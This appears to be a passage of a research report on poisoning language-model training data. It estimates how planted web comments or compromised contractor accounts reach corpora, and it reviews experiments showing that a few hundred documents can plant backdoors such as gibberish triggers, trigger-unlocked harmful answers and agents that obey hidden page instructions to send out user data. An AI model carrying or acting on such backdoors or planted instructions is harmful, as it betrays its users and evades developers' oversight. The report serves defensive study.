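Zhang and colleagues also tested whether filters can tell bad text from good. Three human reviewers examined 322 Poison Fountain documents and found a false claim, a misused programming interface or broken logic in 68 percent. The FineWeb filters passed 13.0 percent of the service's text, compared with 8.7 percent of ordinary pages from the raw crawl, partly because only 28.1 percent of the raw pages were in English. The filters for StarCoder2, a programming model, passed 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary GitHub code, although the bad code would reach them only if someone uploaded it to a public repository.

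Formatting mattered much more than content. When the researchers changed one layout feature in their own version of a maze page, the share of pages that passed FineWeb's filters fell from 91.9 to 16.4 percent, although the text was equally meaningless in both cases.

### Advertisements don't arrive

Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the sample and found no text advertisements. Advertising seems an even easier way to plant text than comments, because anyone with a budget can buy space through an automated exchange and place text on thousands of sites whose owners never approve it.

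The page's code contains only an empty container and a script that loads the advertisement in a visitor's browser. Common Crawl saves the code without running scripts, so 92.9 percent of the slots were empty placeholders. Most of the rest could not be classified, and a tiny fraction held pictures.

Some crawlers run scripts, so the team reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most ad slots then filled, but 75.9 percent of them displayed the ad in a separate frame that the browser isolates from the surrounding page. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. About two thirds of that text was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray code. The team excluded sponsored articles and other ads that site owners place directly, so the result covers only automated advertising.

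Propagandists have run into the same barrier by accident. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media on sites posing as independent news. Many of these sites load their articles by script, so the copies in Common Crawl contained no article text. The network's press releases were ordinary web text, and one of them reached Meta's Llama 3.1, which completed it almost word for word when given its opening.

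### What rewriting removes

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite noisy web pages as clean prose. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed all the filters, using about 300 pages for each kind. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish of the sort that Souly and colleagues used survived in 1.2 percent of the documents. Text meant to teach a model to repeat its earlier instructions survived in 1.0 percent. In examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0 percent of cases but the trigger in only 6.7 percent. Plain claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3 percent.

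The rewriting model drops random strings as noise but keeps opinions written in good English. If a developer rewrote every page and trained only on the results, the gibberish attack in the worked example would need about 530,000 comments instead of 6,300. An attacker spreading a claim would need about 9,700 to get the same number of documents into the corpus. The same paper's training experiments address whether 250 documents are enough to shift a model's opinion.

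### Other pipelines, other rates

All of these inclusion figures come from one filtering pipeline, and other pipelines can keep very different shares of pages. Zhang and colleagues ran the same raw Common Crawl pages through three public pipelines. The filters for C4, an older Google corpus, kept 15.3 percent of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7 percent, and those for DCLM, a later research corpus, kept 0.2 percent. If filters keep comment pages at the same rates as other pages, an attacker might need roughly seventy times as many pages to get the same amount of text into DCLM as into C4.

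The choice of extraction program also affects which pages survive filtering. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three popular extraction programs on the same pages and applied identical filters to the output. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, only 39 percent survived with more than one. They recommend pooling the results, which raised the amount of usable text by up to 71 percent. Developers who do this would presumably also let in more planted comments, since each page has three chances to pass instead of one.

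Companies that keep their methods private are harder still to assess. Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl as a stand-in for large laboratories' own crawlers, which may visit different sites at different intervals. Even laboratories that use Common Crawl may process it differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion raw pages from commercial suppliers and a selected part of Common Crawl. The developer wrote its own program to extract the text and has not published it, so outsiders cannot test whether a planted comment would survive it.

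DFRLab tested a finished model, Llama 3.1, for text from a Russian propaganda site. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording.

### Where developers could stop it

The simplest defence is to drop comments at extraction. Resiliparse, the extraction program that Olmo 3's developers used, has a setting for whether to treat comment sections as main content, and Trafilatura's *Python usage* documents a similar switch in the program used to build FineWeb. Dropping comments also removes genuine discussion, such as corrections and answers to readers' questions. Graf and colleagues also suggest a milder version, in which the developer keeps comments but filters them separately from the article,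 so that a planted comment is judged only on its own text.

At the filtering step, developers could flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Pages with comments pass the other filters more often than average, so this would affect a larger share of the finished corpus than 3.4 percent. Developers could also compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added visitor text as suspect. That would catch a sudden campaign, but it would also flag every blog with active comments, and it can't work for the roughly one third of pages that the crawler is seeing for the first time.

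Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and moderating repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85.2 percent of the pages with comment systems. Stricter WordPress defaults could lower the first term of the formula for every developer who trains on the web, including those who don't inspect their data.

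## Who can reach fine-tuning data, and what it costs

To change a fine-tuning set, an attacker generally has to join or break into one of the groups that produce it: the contractors who write or rank answers, the publishers of open datasets, the developers whose models generate answers in bulk, and the staff and customers whose records a company trains on.

Papers on fine-tuning attacks most often assume that the attacker can insert examples into the training data, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Others assume that the attacker controls the weights, a small add-on that users attach to a model, or an account with a company that fine-tunes models on customers' uploads. A customer of such a company can write every training example, but normally changes only their own copy of the model.

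Studies usually assume that an attacker can tamper with fine-tuning data, but opinions differ on how realistic this is. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls fine-tuning the "arguably more accessible" target. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply the data, but say the feasibility of this is "less well studied" than that of changing web pages.

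### People who write and rank answers

Large developers buy human-written data from vendors that recruit contractors online. Reporters from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 such workers for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Nearly all of them helped to train language models, for instance by writing prompts or judging outputs. According to a magazine passage on the blog beSpacific, the vendor Mercor reports about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, and its rival Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000.

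An attacker could apply for the work or, to avoid using his own name, might try to buy an account on the black market described in AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier pays contractors according to the country they live in, so people in low-wage countries look for accounts registered in Europe or North America. Sellers asked the reporters for $25 for an Indian account and $70 for one that supposedly earned $35 an hour. The reporters paid the $70 and then another $30, but the seller demanded $50 more and never handed over the account, so the asking prices are weak evidence of what access costs.

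Renting an account may cost nothing, because many account holders let someone else do the work and split the wages. A Kenyan worker told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. An attacker who got in this way would earn money. Outlier requires identity verification and says it investigates suspicious accounts, and one man complained that it had blocked 40 of his. But checking an identity document shows who opened an account, not who is using it. The people in the investigation wanted to earn wages or cheat each other, and none of them appears to have tried to alter a model.

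A false account also gives an attacker limited control. The vendor chooses the tasks, and a worker may not learn which model they are for. Projects end without notice, and one worker showed the reporters an account that had no tasks that week. The same worker said many accounts get suspended because reviewers look for poor work, but a poisoned answer can be well written and so may pass review.

One person's share could still be large where the work is specialised. If 100 experts wrote 10,000 answers, a single dishonest one would control about 100, or 1 percent. An annotator who only ranks answers has less power, because they can only choose between versions a model has already written.

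### Olmo 3's supervised set, source by source

Ettinger and colleagues bought little or nothing of this kind for Olmo 3 and used public prompts and model-written answers instead. The table lists the sources of the 2.27 million supervised examples for the smaller reasoning model.

| Source | Examples | Share | Where the prompts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts 3 (maths, science, code) | 941,166 | 41.5% | an open research project |
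| Python Algorithms | 466,677 | 20.6% | the institute, using public code collections |
| Two instruction-following sets | 358,915 | 15.8% | the institute, using earlier public sets |
| Nemotron code | 113,777 | 5.0% | Nvidia |
| SYNTHETIC-2 | 104,569 | 4.6% | the company Prime Intellect |
| Aya | 98,597 | 4.3% | a multilingual project with many volunteers |
| Three safety sets | 89,642 | 4.0% | research groups |
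| WildChat | 83,054 | 3.7% | users of a public chatbot |
| OpenAssistant | 6,800 | 0.3% | volunteers |
| TableGPT | 4,981 | 0.2% | a research group |
| Questions about Olmo itself | 290 | 0.01% | the institute |

To alter a published collection, an attacker would need to have the publisher's login or work for the publisher. Buying a lapsed domain would not help, because the hosting site stores the files themselves rather than links to them. An attacker could also publish a useful dataset and wait for developers to adopt it, which takes only the effort of making the dataset good.

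Each OpenThoughts maths question appears 16 times with different answers, so the 753,000 maths examples come from about 47,000 questions. Anyone who altered one question before the answers were generated would have affected 16 examples.

Two downloadable models generated about 90 percent of the answers, with Alibaba's QwQ-32B accounting for roughly 78 percent of the examples and DeepSeek R1 for 12 percent. Their developers are therefore among those who influenced the data, although they never worked on the dataset itself. The Olmo team evidently expected some of the models' leanings to appear in the data, because one of its filters removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

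Outsiders also wrote some of the tests that decide rewards in reinforcement learning. For 11,040 of the prompts, about a tenth, the team used two outside groups' published programming tests unchanged.

### How many people could write to each corpus

The supervised set draws directly on ten published collections, and the institute's own portions use about half a dozen more. Including the institute and the developers of the two models that wrote answers, about twenty parties could have altered the set. Nobody has counted the owners of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, but if the average owner supplied a thousand pages, there would be about three million owners, not including visitors who can post comments or the people who wrote the GitHub code.

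Text that has reached the supervised set is very likely to stay there. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, the team filtered the set once more to remove irrelevant prompts and answers in which the model called itself something other than Olmo, which left 2,253,916 of 2,268,468 examples, or 99.4 percent. Of the web pages with comments that Graf and colleagues studied, 5.5 percent passed the filters. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since most of the selection for the supervised set had already happened, but the gap is wide enough that an example from an accepted supplier clearly has a far better chance of passing.

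The contrast is weaker for the chatbot users whose conversations are in WildChat. Anyone could use the chatbot, so they were outsiders, much like visitors to a web page. The original collection holds about a million conversations. The reasoning model's supervised set used prompts from about 8 percent of them, and the set for Olmo 3's non-reasoning version used 30 percent. A later release has about 4.8 million conversations, and the reinforcement learning set used 7,129 of them, or 0.15 percent. That is close to the 0.13 percent that Graf and colleagues estimated for text planted on a random web page.

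These users wrote only the questions, and other models wrote new answers. An attacker could have put a trigger into a question, but would have had to trick the answering model into supplying the planted behaviour. The chat logs show that outsiders can still noticeably affect the data. In an intermediate set of 57,819 chat examples, a role-play character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, and the team limited every character to at most ten appearances. The name was frequent enough for the team to spot, but a phrase in a few dozen questions would have been harder to notice.

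### Web pages that write fine-tuning data

Developers increasingly train assistants on records of another model doing tasks, such as searching the web or using a company's software. Anyone who controls a page or tool that the other model encounters can influence the record. The non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 6,600 records of a GPT-5 agent searching Google and fetching pages. These records make up only 0.3 percent of its supervised training data, but in principle any site the agent opened could have put text into that data.

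In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this route on a benchmark of working copies of websites. They hid instructions in pages where a person would not see them, and a model browsing those pages sometimes obeyed by sending its user's information to an outside server. Other models labelled recordings of the browsing and kept only the ones that seemed to make sense, but 1,242 of the 54,000 training examples (2.3 percent) still contained the planted action. A smaller model trained on the 54,000 examples obeyed the same hidden instructions 92 percent of the time, up from 41 percent before training.

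The attacker in this experiment needed no access to the dataset. However, the researchers placed the hidden text on pages that the recording model would visit, while an outsider would have to guess where a developer's agent will go. The experiment did not test how many real pages an outsider would need to place the text on.

Customers and employees could also poison the records a company uses for fine-tuning. Customers write half of every support conversation, as users did in WildChat, and an employee who can edit the database could write both halves. In another test, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the output of a seemingly ordinary compliance-logging tool, and all the planted text reached the student model through the kind of records a company keeps. The company may also have less reason to check these records because it produced them.

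### When people can read the data

One person can check a small fine-tuning set by hand. At two minutes each, 10,000 short examples would take about eight weeks. This is an advantage over pretraining data, which is too large for anyone to read, but it shrinks quickly as fine-tuning sets grow. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,100 working years to read Olmo 3's 45 billion post-training tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives a similar figure, 37.5 billion post-training tokens, for SmolLM3, another open model.

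Programs therefore do most of the checking. The Olmo team's filters looked for faults such as unfinished reasoning, repetition, unclear licences and wrong answers to problems that a program can check. The team chose between versions of the model by comparing them on benchmarks and trying a set of questions by hand. But a poisoned example with a correct answer to an ordinary question would pass most checks like these.

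Boisvert and colleagues tested whether four publicly available safety models could detect their poisoned data. When the attacker had posed as a data supplier, none of the four caught more than 8 percent of the poisoned examples. One of them also flagged 52 percent of the clean examples from a simulated shop, because they contained addresses and credit card numbers. The best result was on the web recordings, where one model caught 69 percent of the poisoned examples with no false alarms, presumably because the hidden instructions were still in the text. Nearly 400 poisoned examples would still have remained in the training set. These models mainly moderate conversations, so a tool built to audit datasets might well do better.

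Vendor chains also make review harder, because the developer may not know who wrote an example. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive big tech should be held accountable* reports an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch research group, which found that Amazon has 18 suppliers of data work. The vendors hire contractors, and some contractors pass the work to people the vendor doesn't know. A developer can read the finished answers, but is unlikely to notice that one person wrote a suspicious number of them under several names.

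### The missing measurement

The 2026 breach at Mercor is the closest known case of outsiders reaching a major supplier of fine-tuning data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login details. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, and the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of its data, including source code and database records. Unconfirmed reports suggested that customers' datasets were also exposed.

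Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The reports describe theft but no altered training examples. Someone who can copy a dataset may not be able to change it. But Mercor served at least three leading developers, so an intruder who could edit its files might have affected several models at once.

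Nobody seems to have published cost estimates for poisoning fine-tuning data comparable to Carlini and colleagues' prices for web domains, or an audit that traced hostile examples through a vendor. No confirmed case of an insider poisoning a commercial model's fine-tuning data has been made public either, perhaps partly because vendors and their customers have little reason to publicise one. An audit of a vendor would be fairly simple. A developer could ask trusted people to submit harmless marked examples through ordinary contractor accounts, without telling the vendor's reviewers, and then count how many reached the finished dataset.

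## Pretraining experiments: how many poisoned documents are enough

Before October 2025, most pretraining poisoning experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* set the share at 0.1 percent of tokens and trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. According to the paper, an attacker could reach this share through Wikipedia alone, which made up 4.3 percent of the source data. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which would make the poison a little under 0.3 percent of the whole. A real attacker could probably edit far less, and in a mix with as little Wikipedia as Olmo 3's, the same calculation gives only 0.0026 percent.

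Poisoning 0.1 percent of a large model's training data takes a great deal of text. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is 260 million tokens. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker would have to get about 155,000 of them into the corpus. At the survival rates in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, that would take about 3.9 million comments on open web pages, compared with 6,300 for 250 documents. The table shows the same calculation for each model size in the study.

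| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The earlier study could not show whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or a certain number of tokens. All of its models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 percent was always 100 million poisoned tokens. Separating the two requires keeping the amount of poison fixed while varying the amount of clean text.

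The result was hard to predict because more clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, so they might need fewer poisoned ones.

### Seventy-two models and one backdoor

Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the dataset. They trained each of the resulting 24 setups with three random seeds to account for variation between runs, for a total of 72 models.

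Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of randomly chosen tokens. Because those tokens are unpredictable, the best a model can do is spread its probability over the whole vocabulary. Once it has learned this, it picks tokens almost at random when it continues a text that contains the trigger.

The team chose gibberish largely because it is easy to measure, even in a half-trained base model, so they could track the backdoor as it developed during each run. Anthropic notes that many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning for the task. Testing one of those would have meant fine-tuning all 72 models, probably at several points in training. A website owner could also conceivably use the gibberish attack, embedding the trigger in the site's pages to make models useless whenever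 they retrieve them.

For the perplexity test, each model continued 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and the threshold for success was an average rise in perplexity of 50. Unlike an attack success rate, this average does not show how many of the 300 continuations turned into gibberish.

### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. In every successful configuration, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, four times the threshold.

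The share of poison in the data did not predict the strength of the backdoor. In Anthropic's published curves for the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by 400 or more in the three larger ones. The smallest model had the weakest backdoor even though the poisoned share of its data was 22 times that of the largest model. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly coincided and ended at increases between about 355 and 460.

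The number of poisoned documents a model had already seen was a much better predictor of whether it would respond to the trigger. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500 in total. They reached that point about a quarter of the way through the 500-document runs and about halfway through the 250-document runs. The smaller models needed somewhat more documents, and the 600-million-parameter model responded after 150 to 250.

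These curves also help explain why 100 documents failed. Training in those runs ended at about the point where the larger models would have started to respond. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the true minimum may be lower than 250. In the longer runs, the larger models produced strong gibberish after 200 to 300 documents, so somewhat fewer than 250 would probably have been enough for them.

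The earlier study's results fit this picture once its percentages are converted to token counts. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the gibberish attack clearly worked at 0.001 percent (one million tokens) but not at 0.0001 percent (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and succeeded with 420,000 (250 documents). The two teams built their poison differently, and the earlier one measured its models after fine-tuning, so the agreement is only rough. Still, both sets of results put the threshold for gibberish somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of tokens.

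### Does clean text dilute the poison at all?

In the main comparison, model size and the amount of clean text increased together. If more clean text weakens the poison slightly and larger models learn it slightly faster, the two effects could cancel out and keep the number of poisoned documents needed constant. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that a separate 2024 study found larger models easier to poison.

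The runs with half and double the usual data are a cleaner test because they vary the amount of text while keeping the model size fixed. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. The same was true of the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the amount of clean text matters little, but only over a fourfold range and for the two smaller model sizes.

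For a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule, it doesn't matter whether dilution is absent or offset by model size. But many developers no longer follow the rule. The smaller Olmo 3 model had about 850 training tokens per parameter, while no model in the study had more than 40. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 250 documents of the same length would make up 0.000007 percent of the tokens, about one twentieth of the smallest share that produced a backdoor in the experiments. The required number of documents may well rise only slightly at 850 tokens per parameter, since a fourfold increase in clean text had no visible effect, but no experiment used a ratio that high.

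### A second backdoor, from English to German

Seventy-two pretraining runs are expensive, so the team used a cheaper method to examine how the poison was distributed. They used Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published the training code, the intermediate versions and the internal state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights). With these, the researchers could resume training the 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through, with poisoned data mixed in.

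They also chose a different behaviour, in which the model was supposed to switch from English to German after the trigger. In each poisoned text, the 300 tokens after the trigger were a German translation of the original passage. Unlike producing gibberish, this required the model to continue the text sensibly. The switch is also easy to check automatically, and a model does not score higher simply for being more capable.

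A backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests would have been closer to a real threat, but researchers cannot measure it during pretraining. A base model without safety training will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger.

The team resumed Pythia's training from its halfway point and continued for 300 steps, with 1,024 texts per step. The poison rate ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, so a run contained between about 300 and 15,000 poisoned texts. When the researchers plotted the attack success rate against the number of poisoned texts seen so far, runs with very different rates followed almost the same curve. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned texts were about equally likely to switch to German, even when the number of clean texts they had seen differed greatly.

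Even the lowest of these rates is about 600 times the share of poison in the 13-billion-parameter gibberish model's training data. The German runs therefore confirm the pattern for a second behaviour, but at a much higher concentration of poison. They do not show how many documents this backdoor would need if an attacker scattered them through a whole corpus.

In a separate test, the researchers checked whether a model already trained on a lot of clean text was harder to poison. They took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches and trained each version on up to ten batches of pure poison, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held constant. All three versions had a high attack success rate after four batches. The last version was no more resistant than the first, although it had been trained on four times as much clean text.

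The poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests, and it switched language on ordinary prompts no more often than before. After the batches of pure poison, triggers similar to the real one sometimes also set off the switch. Further clean training soon corrected this, so a backdoor planted early in pretraining may be harder to detect by the end than one planted late.

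### Many small doses or a few large ones

The team varied both the share of poisoned texts within a poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 percent) and how often a poisoned batch arrived (at every step, every second step or every fifth). When the share was higher, the model needed more poisoned texts in total to learn the backdoor. For a given number of poisoned texts seen, the frequency of poisoned batches hardly mattered.

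Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times before it learns the new behaviour. The optimiser makes one update per batch, however many poisoned documents the batch contains. When poisoned documents make up half of each batch, 1,000 of them produce about two updates, while at 10 percent they produce about ten. The team did not test this hypothesis separately. If it is right, concentrating poison in a few batches makes it less effective, but this would rarely matter in practice because an outsider's documents would almost never land in the same batch.

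In the main experiment, 250 poisoned documents were spread across 260 billion tokens, or about one per billion tokens. With batches the size of Pythia's, the model would make about 500 updates on clean text between one poisoned document and the next. The models still learned the backdoor, so the effect of each document must have largely survived the clean text that followed.

### What further clean training does to the backdoor

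The team tested how well the backdoor survives by continuing to train the German-switching models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell, but slowly. In one run, the researchers gave Pythia five batches of pure poison just before the end of its original schedule and then let it finish on clean text. The success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, it falls about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Removing such a backdoor through clean pretraining might therefore take a very long time, although the same curve may not continue beyond the steps that the team measured.

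The way the poisoned data was mixed into training also affected how quickly the backdoor faded. Three mixtures all reached almost perfect success rates, then decayed at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues say that three cases are too few to support any rule, which seems right. The result does show that two backdoors with the same success rate at the end of poisoning can differ in how firmly the model has learned them, so that success rate is an incomplete measure of the attack.

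### Why 250 is not a general number

The paper found that the number of poisoned documents needed to teach one backdoor in one way stays about constant as the amount of clean data grows. That number can change with the backdoor or the training recipe. In the team's fine-tuning experiments, for instance, the number needed for a German-switching backdoor varied between 20 and 90 when the researchers changed only the learning rate.

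Producing gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to teach a model, because every poisoned document teaches the same behaviour and any sufficiently random output counts as success. Anthropic itself warned that harder behaviours, such as planting flaws in code or getting around safety training, might not follow the same pattern.

In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reported a test of a much harder behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs an attacker's command when the trigger appears. The researchers, some of whom had worked on the 2025 study, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Chinchilla-sized datasets, then post-trained them on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any model size. With 2,500, it worked on 1.4 percent of test prompts for the largest model and at most 0.2 percent for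 the smaller ones, even though the researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. With 50,000, a rare-string trigger worked on 0.6 percent of prompts for the smallest model and 20.8 percent for the middle one.

Part of the gap comes from counting documents rather than tokens. The agent documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as the 250 gibberish documents. But 2,500 agent documents, which contained slightly more tokens than the 250 gibberish documents, still had very little effect. The harder behaviour therefore needed much more text as well as more documents. The agent models had also gone through post-training before the test, unlike the gibberish models, so some of them may have learned the behaviour and then lost it.

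These runs leave open whether the harder behaviour takes a constant number of poisoned documents. In a separate run, with 50,000 poisoned documents in the 4-billion-parameter model's 100 billion training tokens, the attack succeeded on only 0.8 percent of prompts, compared with 20.8 percent for the middle model, trained on 40 billion tokens. Dilution or chance could explain the drop. Each figure comes from a single training run, and when the team repeated the 4-billion-parameter run three times with more poison, the results ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent.

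Fine-tuning studies from 2026 found similar differences between behaviours. In *SilentCall* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model never learned a hidden tool call from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. This supports the idea of a constant number, but the number is three times 250. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) limits the idea further. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the planted behaviour persisted with as many as 400,000 clean ones, but with 500 it weakened as the researchers added clean data. Adding clean data may therefore weaken an attack when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum, but not when it is well above it.

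The clearest exception is *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), in which the percentage of poisoned examples determined the result. The researchers told a model to favour a particular subject, such as Catholicism, removed every open reference to that subject from its answers, and fine-tuned other models on what remained. At the same 40% poisoning rate, a set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

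### Planted opinions and general damage

Most of the experiments in which a constant number of poisoned documents was enough use a trigger that appears nowhere else in the training data. Clean text therefore contains no competing evidence about what should follow the trigger, which is a plausible reason why adding more clean text makes so little difference. An attacker who wants a model to prefer one company over another lacks this advantage, because the web is full of genuine opinions about companies.

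Graf and colleagues tested planted opinions in pretraining, using models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In the smallest base model, poison at 0.001 percent of tokens made the favoured name 3.0 percentage points more likely to win a comparison. The gain was 9.5 points at 0.01 percent and 18.6 points at 0.1 percent. The shift grew gradually with the dose, without the sudden jump seen with gibberish. Because the researchers fixed the share of tokens rather than the number of documents, their experiments do not show whether 250 planted comments would noticeably change a large model's opinion.

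Some attackers may only want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small models on corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose compared with matching clean models. The relative rise was close to C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the runs. Doubling the poison rate therefore multiplies the rise by 2^a, whatever the starting rate. Both constants changed with model size and training length. The compared runs had equal numbers of tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens rose with the poison rate, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, and they deliberately used higher poison rates than studies that did.

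### What a fixed number means for an attacker

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. A bigger corpus draws on more web pages, so an attacker has more places to plant text, while the amount of text needed stays about the same. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the announcement from the AI Security Institute, one of the study's partners, also suggests that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

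Anthropic offered a partial counterargument when it defended its decision to publish. It argued that attackers were mainly limited by getting any text into the training data at all, and that someone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could always make the page longer. This is a fair point about someone who owns a page that developers are certain to use, but it is less convincing for someone posting comments on strangers' websites, who would have to plant about 25 comments on pages with open forms for every one that reached the corpus. Getting 250 documents into the corpus would take that person a few weeks, while 155,000 would require a very large campaign.

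Making one page longer may also be less effective than adding more pages. Filters such as Olmo 3's discard pages that are too long. If a model needs many separate updates to learn a backdoor, it could learn less from a single page whose parts all landed in a few batches than from the same text spread over 250 pages. The experiments did not compare one huge document with many ordinary ones.

### Larger models and other designs

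No one appears to have repeated the gibberish experiment on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. The 2026 pretraining studies used smaller models, with at most 4 billion parameters in the agent experiments and 1.3 billion in Graf and colleagues' work. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion, and leading commercial models are probably much bigger. The result held across a 22-fold range of sizes, so a sudden reversal just above that range seems unlikely, but a slow drift in the required number of documents would be hard to detect from only four sizes.

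All 72 models were dense, meaning that every parameter processes every token. Many recent models, including Instella-MoE, are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. In these models, a poisoned document would change only part of the model, and the published experiments do not show whether that makes a backdoor easier or harder to plant.

Souly and colleagues also tested the gibberish models only as base models, without realistic post-training. They tried a simplified version of post-training on the German-switching Pythia model, fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. But a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have had no reason to train directly against the planted behaviour in this way.

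## Fine-tuning experiments: how many poisoned examples are enough

Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to test a backdoor that undoes a model's refusals, which they could not test in pretraining. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with 8 billion parameters, answer harmful questions that were followed by a three-word trigger and refuse those that were not.

### A hundred times more clean data

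Most of each large training set was ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The poisoned examples were harmful questions that contained the trigger, each with a full answer. For each of these, the team added a harmful question without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the trigger was the only reliable sign of when to comply. They generated the harmful questions with another model and kept only those that Llama initially refused.

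The team varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, passed through each set once, and ran each combination five times. The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data made almost no difference. To describe the pattern, they had a program search for a simple formula that fitted the results. It found

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

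where n is the number of examples in the set and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and n raised to a power near zero is close to 1 whether n is a thousand or a hundred thousand. By this formula, a 50 percent success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 1.7 percent to 0.02 percent. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers deserve less trust than the weak dependence on n.

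The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which keeps the weights and the training method private. Adding more clean data again made little difference. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the learning rate, the training method or the model's size. They also planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, the success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest set and under 0.1 percent of the largest.

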